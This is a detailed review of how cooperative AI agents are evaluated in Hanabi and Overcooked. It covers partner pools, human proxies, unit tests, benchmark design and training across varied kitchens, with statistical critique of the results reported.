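Raising the entropy coefficient almost closed the gap between seeds but did not improve scores with the bots trained on human games. The programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote scored about five points lower than the high-entropy agents in cross-play, but did far better with both kinds of outside partner. A tester who chose an agent by its cross-play score would have picked the one that did worst with the bots trained on human games.

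Hu and colleagues saw a similar drop with human players in 2020. The self-play agent they chose for the trial averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Even though failed teams kept the points they had already scored, it averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, compared with 15.75 for their Other-Play agent.

To find the cause of the low scores with Will-Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of the bot's conventions. The new programs scored 20.25 with the bot, up from 14.87. Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so unfamiliar conventions accounted for most of the shortfall.

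## Choosing artificial partners for a test

Cross-play gives little evidence of how an agent will do with partners not trained by its own method, and testing with people is expensive, so most testers use artificial partners. Which partners they choose can decide the result. In the Hanabi tests by Chirra and colleagues, off-belief learning agents did well with bots trained on human games and badly with Will-Hanabi, although both take their conventions from the same community of players.

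### What each kind of partner costs and misses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, reviewed the partners that Overcooked researchers had used and rated their cost. The table follows their ratings.

| Partner | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | Low | They resemble the partners that many methods already train with |
| Agents from rival methods | Low | They may overlap with the tested agent's own training partners |
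| Agents that act at random | Low | They have no skill to coordinate with |
| Rule-based programs | High | Someone has to write each one by hand, for one game |
| Clones of human players | Medium | They need recorded games and get lost outside them |
| Purpose-built pools | Low | They include only the habits that the designer thought of |

Adding more self-play agents does not guarantee more variety. Wang and colleagues plotted the behaviour of a population of agents that differed in random seed, training settings and network design, and found that they had all learned to play in much the same way. Similarly, Wolski and colleagues found that, for Other-Play, partners from different implementations were no harder to work with than partners from different seeds. Testing with self-play agents also gives fictitious co-play an unfair advantage, because it trains with the same kind of partner.

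Rule-based programs are reproducible, and anyone can read the code to see what a partner will do. But simple ones tend to play more literally than people. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If a card could be any of eight unseen cards, three of which would fit the stacks, the literal failure probability is 5/8. If such plays fail only one time in eight, the gap is 50 percentage points, and the hints probably carried more than their literal meaning.

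In 425 games between people, the gap was 26.2 points. In simulated games among seven simple rule-based programs it was −0.6, largely because most of the cards these programs played were certain to succeed. Testing an agent with such programs therefore cannot show whether it understands implied meaning. Results also depend on which program is used. In an older set of games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, people played with one of three bots and took similar risks with each: the literal failure probability of their plays was 38 to 41 per cent. Their plays actually failed 34.4 per cent of the time with a bot that gave hints without regard to intent, and as little as 14.4 per cent of the time with a bot that chose hints to prompt a particular action.

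### Building a pool with ZSC-Eval

Wang and colleagues wanted partners that were cheap to make, varied, and different from the ones agents train with. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, starts by giving each partner a preference of its own, through the reward it receives in training:

$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the game's ordinary reward in state $s$ after the actions $a$, $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened, and $w_j$ is the bonus or penalty for that event. In Overcooked, the weight for taking an onion from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10, and the weight for delivering a soup can be −20 or 0. A partner with a weight of −20 for deliveries will leave them to someone else. At most three events have a non-zero weight at once, which rules out very strange behaviour. The ordinary reward stays in the sum so that the partner has no reason to sabotage the work.

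For each set of weights, the researchers train two agents together. One receives the altered reward and becomes a candidate test partner. The other receives only the ordinary reward and learns to work with the candidate, so it serves as an approximate best response. The researchers discard any candidate that cannot deliver a soup even with its trained teammate. In Overcooked, this produced up to 194 candidates.

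Many of these candidates call for the same kind of teamwork. A cook who refuses to touch onions and a cook who always waits with a plate have different habits, but both need a teammate who fills the pot. An agent that can fill pots would do well with both, and a pool full of such partners would test the same skill repeatedly. ZSC-Eval therefore selects partners by how much their best responses differ, not how much the partners themselves differ.

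The researchers measure the diversity of a set of partners by counting how often each event occurs when a best response plays with its partner. They write the counts as a vector $\theta_i$, form a matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, and use its determinant as the measure of diversity. With two partners and two events, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0) give a determinant of 0 because the second partner adds no diversity, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. The software draws many subsets of partners and keeps the one with the largest determinant. To vary skill, the researchers add earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when the best response could score only about half as much with them. The final pools had 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two.

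### Raw scores and relative scores

A good agent cannot score much with a partner who barely helps. ZSC-Eval therefore divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{relative score}=\frac{S(\pi,\rho)}{S(BR(\rho),\rho)}$$

This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, the best response scores 200 with a fast partner and 40 with a slow one.

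| | Fast partner | Slow partner | Mean score | Mean relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 180 | 10 | 95 | (0.90 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.575 |
| Agent B | 140 | 36 | 88 | (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80 |

Agent A has the higher mean score because nearly all the points come from the fast partner. Agent B scores almost as high with the slow partner as any agent could. A is the better choice if the aim is to serve as many soups as possible across all users, but B is better if each user matters equally.

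The relative score depends on the quality of the best response, which is itself only a trained agent. If training had produced a best response that scored 20 with the slow partner, B's ratio with that partner would have been 1.8. Readers need the best-response scores as well as the ratios to notice such a problem.

To combine the ratios, Wang and colleagues drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and average the rest. This makes the result steadier but discards the worst failures. With 20 partners, an agent that scores nothing with five of them gets the same mark as an otherwise identical agent that does badly with those five. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, which leaves out the same results. A tester who uses this toolkit should also report the lowest scores.

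### Does the pool rank methods as people do?

Wang and colleagues checked their pool against 145 people aged 18 to 35, recruited through a university. Each person played one-minute games with seven agents in two kitchens. The researchers then ranked five training methods by their scores with people, and compared this order with the orders from three sets of artificial partners. These are the ranks for Counter Circuit:

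| Method | People | ZSC-Eval | Human proxy | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum-entropy population training | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative open-ended learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On Coordination Ring, it was 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and the human proxy, and 0.70 for self-play partners.

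This is a very small test, because five methods can be ranked in only 120 different orders. Five of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human ranking, and another five have a correlation of -0.90 or lower. The exact two-sided p-value for a correlation of 0.90 is therefore 10/120, or about 0.08. A perfect match has a p-value of 0.017. ZSC-Eval and the human proxy produced the same order on Coordination Ring, so the evidence for preferring ZSC-Eval comes from only one kitchen.

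Ordinary self-play also came last in every list, as anyone in the field would have predicted. Without it, the correlations on Counter Circuit become 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80, and with only four methods left, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.08. If the human ranking is right, one bad mismatch is enough to show that self-play partners can mislead a tester, but it would take more than one good match to show that ZSC-Eval's partners won't.

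The pool may also favour one of the methods. Hidden-utility self-play, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trains with partners that have event-based preferences, much like those in ZSC-Eval. The two sets of partners differ mainly in how the designers select them and how far they restrict the rewards. Across nine kitchens and three population sizes, this method came first in 13 of 27 comparisons. It may deserve that result, since it also came first with people on Counter Circuit. On Coordination Ring, however, it came third with people and second in ZSC-Eval.

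The Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens barely separated the methods, and even ordinary self-play did well in them, so averaging over the standard kitchens makes the differences between methods look smaller. The methods also came closer to the best response with weaker partners than with expert ones, and training with a larger population helped less with the experts. In a football game with three attackers, self-play had a relative score of 0.20, while the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81 and their confidence intervals mostly overlapped. The toolkit can evidently handle a second game and more than two players, but the football results mainly confirmed that self-play is worse.

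Chirra and colleagues object to artificial pools in general. They argue that a pool can be diverse and held-out without resembling the partners an agent will meet in use, so they used only bots tied to human play. Wang and colleagues partly agree, conceding that someone has to write the list of events and that real partners may have habits no event on the list describes. A fixed set of bonuses can't easily represent a person who learns or gets tired during the game. The pool is still a sensible way to screen agents before a trial with people, provided the agents did not train on a similar pool.

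### Unit tests for rare situations

Even a varied pool of partners yields only an average score over the situations that happen to come up. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small piece of behaviour at a time. The tester sets up a situation in the Overcooked kitchen where the sensible next step is clear, and sees whether the agent takes that step. In one test, the partner is already holding a plate, so the agent should fetch an onion for the left pot, whatever the partner's style of play.

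The tests fall into three groups: unusual states of the kitchen, unusual partners, and partners that an agent can handle only by remembering what they did earlier. After writing a first set, the tester watches trained agents play and adds a test for each new kind of mistake. A good addition would be a test with plates on the counters, which made Carroll and colleagues' demonstration agents get stuck.

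Knott and colleagues checked whether their unit tests added anything to the usual measure, the average reward with 20 models of human players. Some of their agents started every training game from the normal position, and others started from states recorded in games between people. The recorded starts raised the unit-test scores for unusual kitchen states and for partners that require memory. Average reward did not change for agents trained with a single human model, and it fell for agents trained with 20 models. A tester who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

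The two measures also disagreed in the opposite direction. Training with a mixture of cloned and hand-designed human models raised the average reward but did not change the unit-test score. No agent scored above 65 per cent on the unit tests.

A pass rate gives a situation that comes up once in a thousand games as much weight as one that comes up every minute, so it doesn't estimate how well an agent will do in use. The designers also decide what counts as sensible, and a good agent might fail a test because it found another solution. But unit tests need no participants, and a failed test points to something specific to fix. Knott and colleagues add that even a study with real people is likely to miss some rare situations that will occur after release. That is a reason to run unit tests even when the budget covers a human trial.

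### Human proxies for Hanabi

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a public test around human proxies, which they kept hidden from the people who take it. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. Of these, 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three. The players use the H-Group conventions, a system of hints and responses that a community of players publishes and teaches. The researchers trained four proxies on these games, two for each team size.

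The researchers began with behavioural cloning, training a network with a memory of the game so far to predict the next human move. They shuffled the card colours during training to help it generalize. The clones learned human conventions but were fragile, because they had no examples to copy in positions unlike any in their data. When they played with copies of themselves, the two two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the two three-player clones did so in 76 and 66 per cent.

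The researchers then let each clone improve through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}\big)$$

Training minimizes $L$. $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the proxy's probabilities for each move differ from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and lower for the three-player ones. After this stage, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves and scored zero in at most one game in a thousand.

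### How human are the proxies?

Self-play can quickly replace human conventions with private ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether their proxies had kept the human conventions, using human games left out of training. In two-player games, the proxy's most likely move matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, which was 3 points below the original clone for one proxy and 8 points below for the other. The person's move was among the proxy's four most likely 95 per cent of the time. In three-player games, the most likely move matched the person's in only 43 to 44 per cent of cases.

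The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a new clone and improved it with different values of the penalty $\lambda$. At 0.13, the improved agent predicted about 60 per cent of human moves and had the best self-play score, 23.42. An agent improved without the penalty predicted only 33 per cent and coordinated badly with the clone it had started from. The penalty therefore preserved human habits that self-play would otherwise have erased.

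Their other evidence is weaker. The proxies worked well with the clones, but each proxy had started as one of those clones. The two-player proxies gave a hint on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 per cent for people, and knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. But two players can match on both measures and still mean different things by the same hint. The researchers also reviewed one game move by move and judged that 58 of the 66 moves followed the H-Group conventions.

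Common moves dominate all of these measures. Fukushima and Puphal used the convention gap to study rare ones. One H-Group convention, the finesse, uses a hint about one card to tell the partner to play a different card. In games between people, players who had just seen a colour hint about another card sometimes played a card that had received no hint. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did.

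Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public games. It learned the most common convention, playing the newest card as soon as a colour hint touches it, and its gap for that convention was 59.9 points. For plays that followed a colour hint to a different card, the gap was 61.3 points in human games and −5.7 for the clone. Such plays make up about one per cent of the public games, so the clone had few examples to learn from.

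But part of this drop may be due to the partner. The clone scored zero in every game with its own copy, so Fukushima and Puphal had to pair it with an off-belief learning agent, which hardly ever uses a finesse. A real H-Group player who read that agent's hints as finesses would have made mistakes too. Clones also improve with more data. When Fukushima and Puphal cloned the off-belief agent, the correlation between its conventions and the clone's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. They did not test the challenge's two-player proxies, which learned from about 100,000 games and then had further training, so it is still unclear whether those proxies understand a finesse.

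### The hidden test and its first results

Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games for researchers to train on, 1,858 of them with two players. They kept the proxies and the remaining games on their own server. A researcher registers an evaluation in advance and receives a private key for one run of 1,000 games with a given team size. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see, and the results go on a public leaderboard. Entrants can then take an optional second test of how well their agent predicts moves in hidden human games.

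This arrangement makes it much harder to tune an agent to the test, because a developer cannot train an agent directly with the proxies or try twenty versions against them and report the best. The researchers also had to keep some of the games hidden, because an ordinary method with access to the full dataset could nearly match the proxies' own score of 22.76. An agent trained as a best response to a clone of the public games scored 19.41, while the same kind of agent trained with a clone of the full dataset scored 22.59.

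These are the two-player results for trained agents, leaving out a language model that the researchers also tried:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a cloned human | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Cloning, then self-play with the penalty | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
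| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Cloning alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

The best agent was trained without any human games, and Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of small amounts of human data. Other-Play's median score of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91, so it must have played many games well and lost many others completely, which makes it a very different teammate from an agent that always scores 14.

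Scores range from 0 to 25, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent games is at most 0.4. Off-belief learning's lead over the best response to a clone is therefore probably real for these two agents and these proxies. The leaderboard is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because fictitious co-play and ordinary self-play had only one training run each. For the methods that used human data, the researchers entered the best of three runs, chosen by how well it predicted human moves. The 0.1 difference between fictitious co-play and Other-Play doesn't show that either method is better.

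The two-player test also has only two proxies, and they play about as well with each other as each does with a copy of itself. By Bard and colleagues' standard, that means they share one set of conventions, so the test covers little more than one style of play.

That style comes from an unusual group of players. Fukushima and colleagues expect hanab.live players to rely on conventions more than most, since their community teaches these conventions. The data also leave out failed games. The lowest score in the public two-player games is 13. Those games average 23.37, whereas Fukushima and Puphal's broader sample of completed games from the same site averaged 18.52. The hidden two-player games average 23.09 and include no zeros. The proxies have therefore had little chance to learn how people behave when a game is going badly, which is when an unfamiliar partner is most likely to need help.

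Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies in live play with people, which they call "the ultimate validation" and leave to future work. Chirra and colleagues reported results for newer agents in November 2026, also without human players. Their best agent is a neural network trained by self-play, with an added incentive to choose the same moves as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from a description of the H-Group conventions. It averaged 21.75 with the challenge's bots, compared with 19.70 for off-belief learning. These scores do not belong in the 2025 table, because the bots averaged 23.80 with their own copies in this test, while both two-player proxies scored below 23 in the original test.

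The same network averaged 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, so it scored well with two very different stand-ins for an H-Group player. Off-belief learning's scores with the two differed by more than 14 points. The challenge's proxies may be more tolerant of moves that don't fit the convention, since they take the whole history of the game into account and can react to such moves. Will-Hanabi may be less tolerant of them than any person would be. Until someone tests these agents with real H-Group players, a high score with the proxies alone is weak evidence that an agent has learned the conventions, and a tester working in Hanabi should report scores with both the proxies and Will-Hanabi.

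## Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Testing an agent with varied partners is not enough if every test takes place in the kitchen where it trained. In Overcooked, the floor plan largely determines what good teamwork is. Passing onions across the counter is the best plan in Counter Circuit, but Cramped Room has no counter between the cooks. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can therefore learn a route and a role without learning how to work with a partner.

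Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, mapped where self-play agents went in Counter Circuit. In one training run the agents circled clockwise and the cook at the top did more of the work, while in another they circled anticlockwise and the cook at the bottom did more. The researchers think that self-play agents learn instructions like "move to the third cell from the left and interact", when they need the idea of cooking onions and delivering soup.

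A small game shows the benefits and limits of training with varied partners. Two players start on opposite sides of an empty grid and earn points for each step they spend on two different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a habit, such as one player always going up and the other down, and fail with partners from other training runs. Fictitious co-play agents do better because they have practised with both habits, but they fail once the green squares move. Jha and colleagues trained a third kind of agent by self-play, shuffling the squares and starting positions in every game. It scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement left out of its training, where perfect play earns 0.955.

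If an agent will only work in one kitchen, testing it there with new partners is enough. Any broader claim requires testing it in new kitchens too.

### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that changes both the kitchen and the partner. Developers may train in as many generated kitchens as they like, but not in the test kitchens. The generator starts with an empty grid and places the walls, the two cooks, the serving hatches, the onion piles, the pots and the bowls, in that order. In the paper's experiments, each kitchen had up to 15 walls and one or two of each item.

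They compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens:

- Domain randomization places everything at random.
- Prioritized level replay also starts from random kitchens, but returns more often to those where the agent seems to have most to learn.
- ACCEL makes small edits to existing kitchens, such as moving a pot or removing a wall.
- PAIRED trains a second program to design the kitchens, and rewards it for kitchens where one student agent does much better than another. Such a kitchen must be solvable, but at least one student hasn't mastered it.

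They combined each method with three neural networks. The basic one had a memory of the game so far, the second added a "mixture of experts" layer that divides the work among four smaller networks, and the third used a different kind of memory. They trained each combination five times, for about 400 million steps per run.

The test kitchens are the five standard layouts and a set of mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues put the size of the second set at 32 in their text but 28 in a figure caption. Anyone who repeats the test should count the kitchens in the released code and report that number.

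The benchmark has three test modes. In self-play, the agent works with a copy of itself in all the test kitchens, so only the kitchen is new. In cross-play, it works with agents trained in other runs of the same method. In the ad hoc mode, its partners come from two pools of 24 agents, one made by fictitious co-play and the other by maximum-entropy population training, with weak, middling and skilled versions of each agent. Cross-play and the ad hoc mode use only the five standard layouts. The ad hoc partners trained in the same kitchen where the test takes place, so the kitchen is new only to the agent.

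Besides the average score, the researchers report how often a pair "solves" a kitchen, which means delivering at least two soups in a game. They chose this threshold to separate purposeful play from lucky random moves.

These are the average self-play scores in the five standard layouts. One soup is worth 20 points.

| Training kitchens | Basic network | Mixture of experts | Other memory |
|---|---|---|---|
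| Domain randomization | 2.84 | 4.21 | 0.06 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 | 0.02 |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 204.44 | 216.76 | 166.63 |

The bottom row shows that a single network can learn all five kitchens and make about eleven soups a game. The low scores therefore came from training that did not carry over, not from networks that were too small for the task.

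Only PAIRED with the mixture of experts generalized even partly, and it averaged less than one soup a game. It solved 14.7 per cent of games, while no other combination reached 5 per cent. It did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where it solved 40 per cent, and almost never delivered a soup in Counter Circuit. (The researchers' text names Cramped Room as its other partial success, but their table of results points to Coordination Ring, so two rows may have changed places.)

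In the transformed kitchens, the same combination averaged 19.9 points and domain randomization 13.1. Ruhdorfer and colleagues grouped these kitchens so that the best strategy within a group differs only in direction. The scores still fluctuated widely, so the agents had not learned strategies that work when the direction changes. PAIRED also did worse than domain randomization in both groups of squeezed kitchens.

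The researchers compared the kitchens where their strongest agent scored best and worst. It averaged up to 84 points in the best, while the worst tended to have narrow corridors or long distances between items. The training kitchens partly explain this. Soup was impossible to make in about a quarter of the random ones, because nobody had checked them, and many others required long detours. The kitchens that the methods favoured also tended to be open and simple, with little need for the cooks to depend on each other.

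### What the partner contributes

With skilled partners, the two-soup threshold stops working. These are the average scores with the fictitious co-play pool, rounded to whole points:

| Kitchen | Agent that stands still | Random agent | PAIRED with mixture of experts | Agent trained in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 5 | 7 | 46 | 126 |
| Counter Circuit | 0 | 9 | 12 | 23 |
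| Cramped Room | 21 | 66 | 72 | 121 |
| Forced Coordination | 0 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Coordination Ring | 1 | 20 | 24 | 60 |

In Cramped Room, PAIRED scored 72 points and an agent pressing buttons at random scored 66, so the partner was doing nearly all the cooking. The random agent "solved" 69 per cent of its games there, compared with 78 per cent for PAIRED. PAIRED clearly contributed something only in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen. With the other pool of partners, the random agent scored slightly higher than PAIRED in Counter Circuit.

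The last column shows that knowing the kitchen isn't enough either. The agent trained in the test kitchens averaged 217 points with a copy of itself, but 70 with these partners. Some of that drop is due to weak partners in the pool, so it doesn't measure only the effect of unfamiliar partners.

### Training across many kitchens

Jha and colleagues had more success. They asked whether practice in many kitchens could also prepare an agent for new partners, even if it only ever trained with itself. In the notation used earlier, fictitious co-play and their method, cross-environment cooperation, maximise different averages:

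$$J_{\text{partners}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi,\rho;m_0)\big],\qquad J_{\text{kitchens}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

Fictitious co-play varies the partner $\rho$ in one fixed kitchen $m_0$, whereas cross-environment cooperation varies the kitchen $m$ and always pairs the agent with a copy of itself.

To make a training kitchen, their generator picks one of the five standard layouts and removes everything except the walls. It places one onion pile, one plate pile, one pot and one serving hatch where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second of each wherever there is room. In the two kitchens that a counter divides, it puts one cook on each side. Half of the time it rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. If the items end up in the same positions as in a held-out kitchen, it starts again. The generator can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens, all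 of them solvable.

The researchers trained six agents per method for 3 billion steps each. The comparison agents were trained with ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), which mixes random moves into the partner's play and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. The comparison agents trained separately in each standard layout, while the cross-environment agents never trained on those layouts in full.

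The cross-environment agents averaged 131 points in cross-play on the five standard layouts, beating all three comparison methods in the layouts those methods had trained in. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Training the cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps in a single standard layout raised their scores in the standard layouts but lowered them in the new ones. A developer who finishes training an agent in the test kitchen may therefore raise its published score while damaging the skill that score is supposed to measure.

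High cross-play scores could also mean that all six agents happened to learn the same habit. Jha and colleagues checked this by pairing agents from different methods, and the cross-environment agents still did about as well as those from population training.

They then recruited 80 people online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents. The cross-environment agents scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen. In the ratings, people preferred the cross-environment agents, which also collided with their partners least. The researchers suggest that these agents give way more readily, which is pleasant but can lower the score when the person's plan is poor. People found the agents trained in a single kitchen other than the test kitchen the most frustrating.

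### Were the test kitchens new?

The test kitchens had the same walls as the training kitchens, and the 100 extra kitchens came from the same generator, so neither set tests whether the agents can handle different walls. The check for duplicates is also weak, because it rejects a kitchen only when all the items match, so a copy with one pot moved could get through.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues made this objection in the version of their paper published in 2025. They retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in the 32 transformed kitchens. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games, while PAIRED averaged 19.9.

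This is strong evidence against a claim that the agents can cook in any kitchen, though Ruhdorfer and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. It weakens the finding about partners much less. In the standard layouts, the rival agents had trained in the same kitchen used for the test, so familiarity with the layout cannot explain why they did worse than agents that had only seen variations of it. The results suggest that practice in many rearranged kitchens helps with new partners and further rearrangements, but not with different kinds of floor plan.

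Many of the training kitchens in the Generalisation Challenge were useless, so its poor results do not prove that wider generalization is impossible. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful way to make training kitchens. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens, removed duplicates, and used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach every item. They did not take the walls from the test layouts, which were five kitchens from an earlier study, ranging from easy to hard.

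During training, the agent's partners were frozen earlier versions of itself. For each partner, You et al. kept a list of up to 1,000 kitchens where the pair had scored lowest, and the agent practised in those more often. They compared this method with three other ways of choosing kitchens. With a human proxy as the partner, the new method came first in all five unseen layouts, averaged over three training runs. With 20 students as partners, it came first in all but the hardest layout.

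All four methods trained agents in many kitchens, so the study compares ways of choosing kitchens but cannot show how much the variety itself helped. The choice does matter, since two methods designed for competitive or single-player games did worse in the cross-play test than picking kitchens at random. You et al. also admit that always training on the lowest-scoring pairings can waste time on ones that are too hard to learn from, and that earlier versions of one agent are not very diverse partners.

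### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues tried adding partner variety to their own method by combining it with E3T, so that half of the partner's behaviour was random while the kitchens kept changing. The average in the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They blame the extra noise and think such training would need larger networks and more time.

Zhang and colleagues later got the combination to work. They first trained a set of partners by self-play, each across many generated kitchens, and saved early, middle and late versions of six of them. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move, so this task pushes the agent to track what the partner is doing. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

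Their clearest evidence comes from a simple foraging game with two goals, in which two players earn a reward only when they stand on the same goal. The researchers varied the goal positions and the partner separately. All the methods did well when the positions and partner were both familiar. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goal positions were new. Cross-environment agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new they scored about half as much as the combined method.

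In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard layouts, even though most of its rivals had trained in them and it had not. It also beat cross-environment cooperation in 100 new kitchens and scored highest with human proxies. Later, 73 people tested it in two of the standard layouts. But Zhang and colleagues used Jha and colleagues' generator, so the objection about familiar walls applies here too. The new agent also differs from a cross-environment agent in both its partners and its prediction task, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in Overcooked came from partner variety.

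The partners were not unusually diverse. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each training pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. On their scale, where 0 means complete agreement, their pool averaged 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31 and below the 0.43 of a method designed to maximise differences. Their method's advantage over those two therefore probably came from the kitchens and the prediction task.

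Another approach is to choose the kitchen and the partner as a pair. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, create partners by mixing the agent's own play with random and biased moves. They try each partner in a generated kitchen for several games and score the pairing by

$$\ell=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Mean}(R)^2}$$

where $R$ is the score of a game. The value is high when the pair usually fails but occasionally succeeds, and zero when it always earns the same positive score. The agent trains on the pairings with the highest values. The researchers report that this beats their comparison methods on the Generalisation Challenge. It also needs no separate set of trained partners, which makes it cheaper than Zhang and colleagues' method.

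### Can one kind of variety replace the other?

Partner variety cannot replace kitchen variety. Fictitious co-play agents train with many partners, and they still scored zero in new kitchens.

Kitchen variety can replace some partner variety, depending on the game. In the standard Overcooked layouts, training across many kitchens worked better than fictitious co-play. This is probably because most failures there come from unfamiliar states, as Gessler and colleagues found, and an agent that has practised in millions of kitchens has seen an enormous range of states. In the foraging game, the players have to choose between two equally good goals, and moving the goals around doesn't help them predict which one a stranger will choose. Training across many kitchens doesn't remove conventions in Overcooked either. Zhang and colleagues saw agents trained this way set off in different directions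 in Coordination Ring.

Similarly, when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of rewarded squares to their own small game, giving the players four equally good plans to choose from, the cross-environment agent's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404. It still beat the other methods, but it was no longer close to perfect play.

Training can also widen an agent's experience without varying the kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports substantial gains in the standard layouts this way, with fewer training samples than cross-environment cooperation. This method may be the better choice for an agent with one known workplace, but the results don't show how well it would work in other kitchens.

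### Mirroring a known kitchen

A tester who cannot build a new set of kitchens can start by mirroring an old one. Swapping left and right changes positions but preserves the distances, the bottlenecks and the best division of labour, so a sound agent's score should hardly change. Rotation works too, but a quarter turn swaps the grid's width and height, and some networks cannot accept the new shape without padding.

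A trained partner may itself have memorised the original kitchen, and its failure in the mirrored one would then look like the agent's. Experimenters can avoid this by showing the partner the unmirrored picture and swapping left and right in the moves it chooses. The partner then behaves exactly as it did in the original kitchen, so any difference comes from the agent. Giving the agent the same translation tests the software, because the agent's score should return to its original level. If it doesn't, the mirrored kitchen probably contains a mistake.

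If the score drops, the tester should next pair the agent with its own copy in the mirrored kitchen:

| With its own copy | With the partner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent memorised the floor plan and cannot cook here, so the result says little about cooperation |
| Normal | Low | The agent can cook here but relies on a habit tied to left and right, such as clockwise traffic |
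| Normal | Normal | The agent does not depend on the direction of this kitchen |

A random agent and one that stands still should also be tested in the mirrored kitchen, because a capable partner can score well even with a useless teammate. A small drop in score is less worrying with human partners, because people who habitually pass on the right will do so in both versions of the kitchen.

An agent that fails in the mirror image of Counter Circuit has not learned to cook with a partner in general. If its developers said only that it works well with strangers in Counter Circuit, the failure shows how narrow that claim is but does not refute it.

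Passing is weaker evidence, because a mirrored kitchen needs no new strategy. It is weaker still if the agent trained on flipped or rotated kitchens; Jha and colleagues' agents, for example, trained on rotated ones. Nearly symmetrical kitchens are also poor choices, since mirroring them changes very little.

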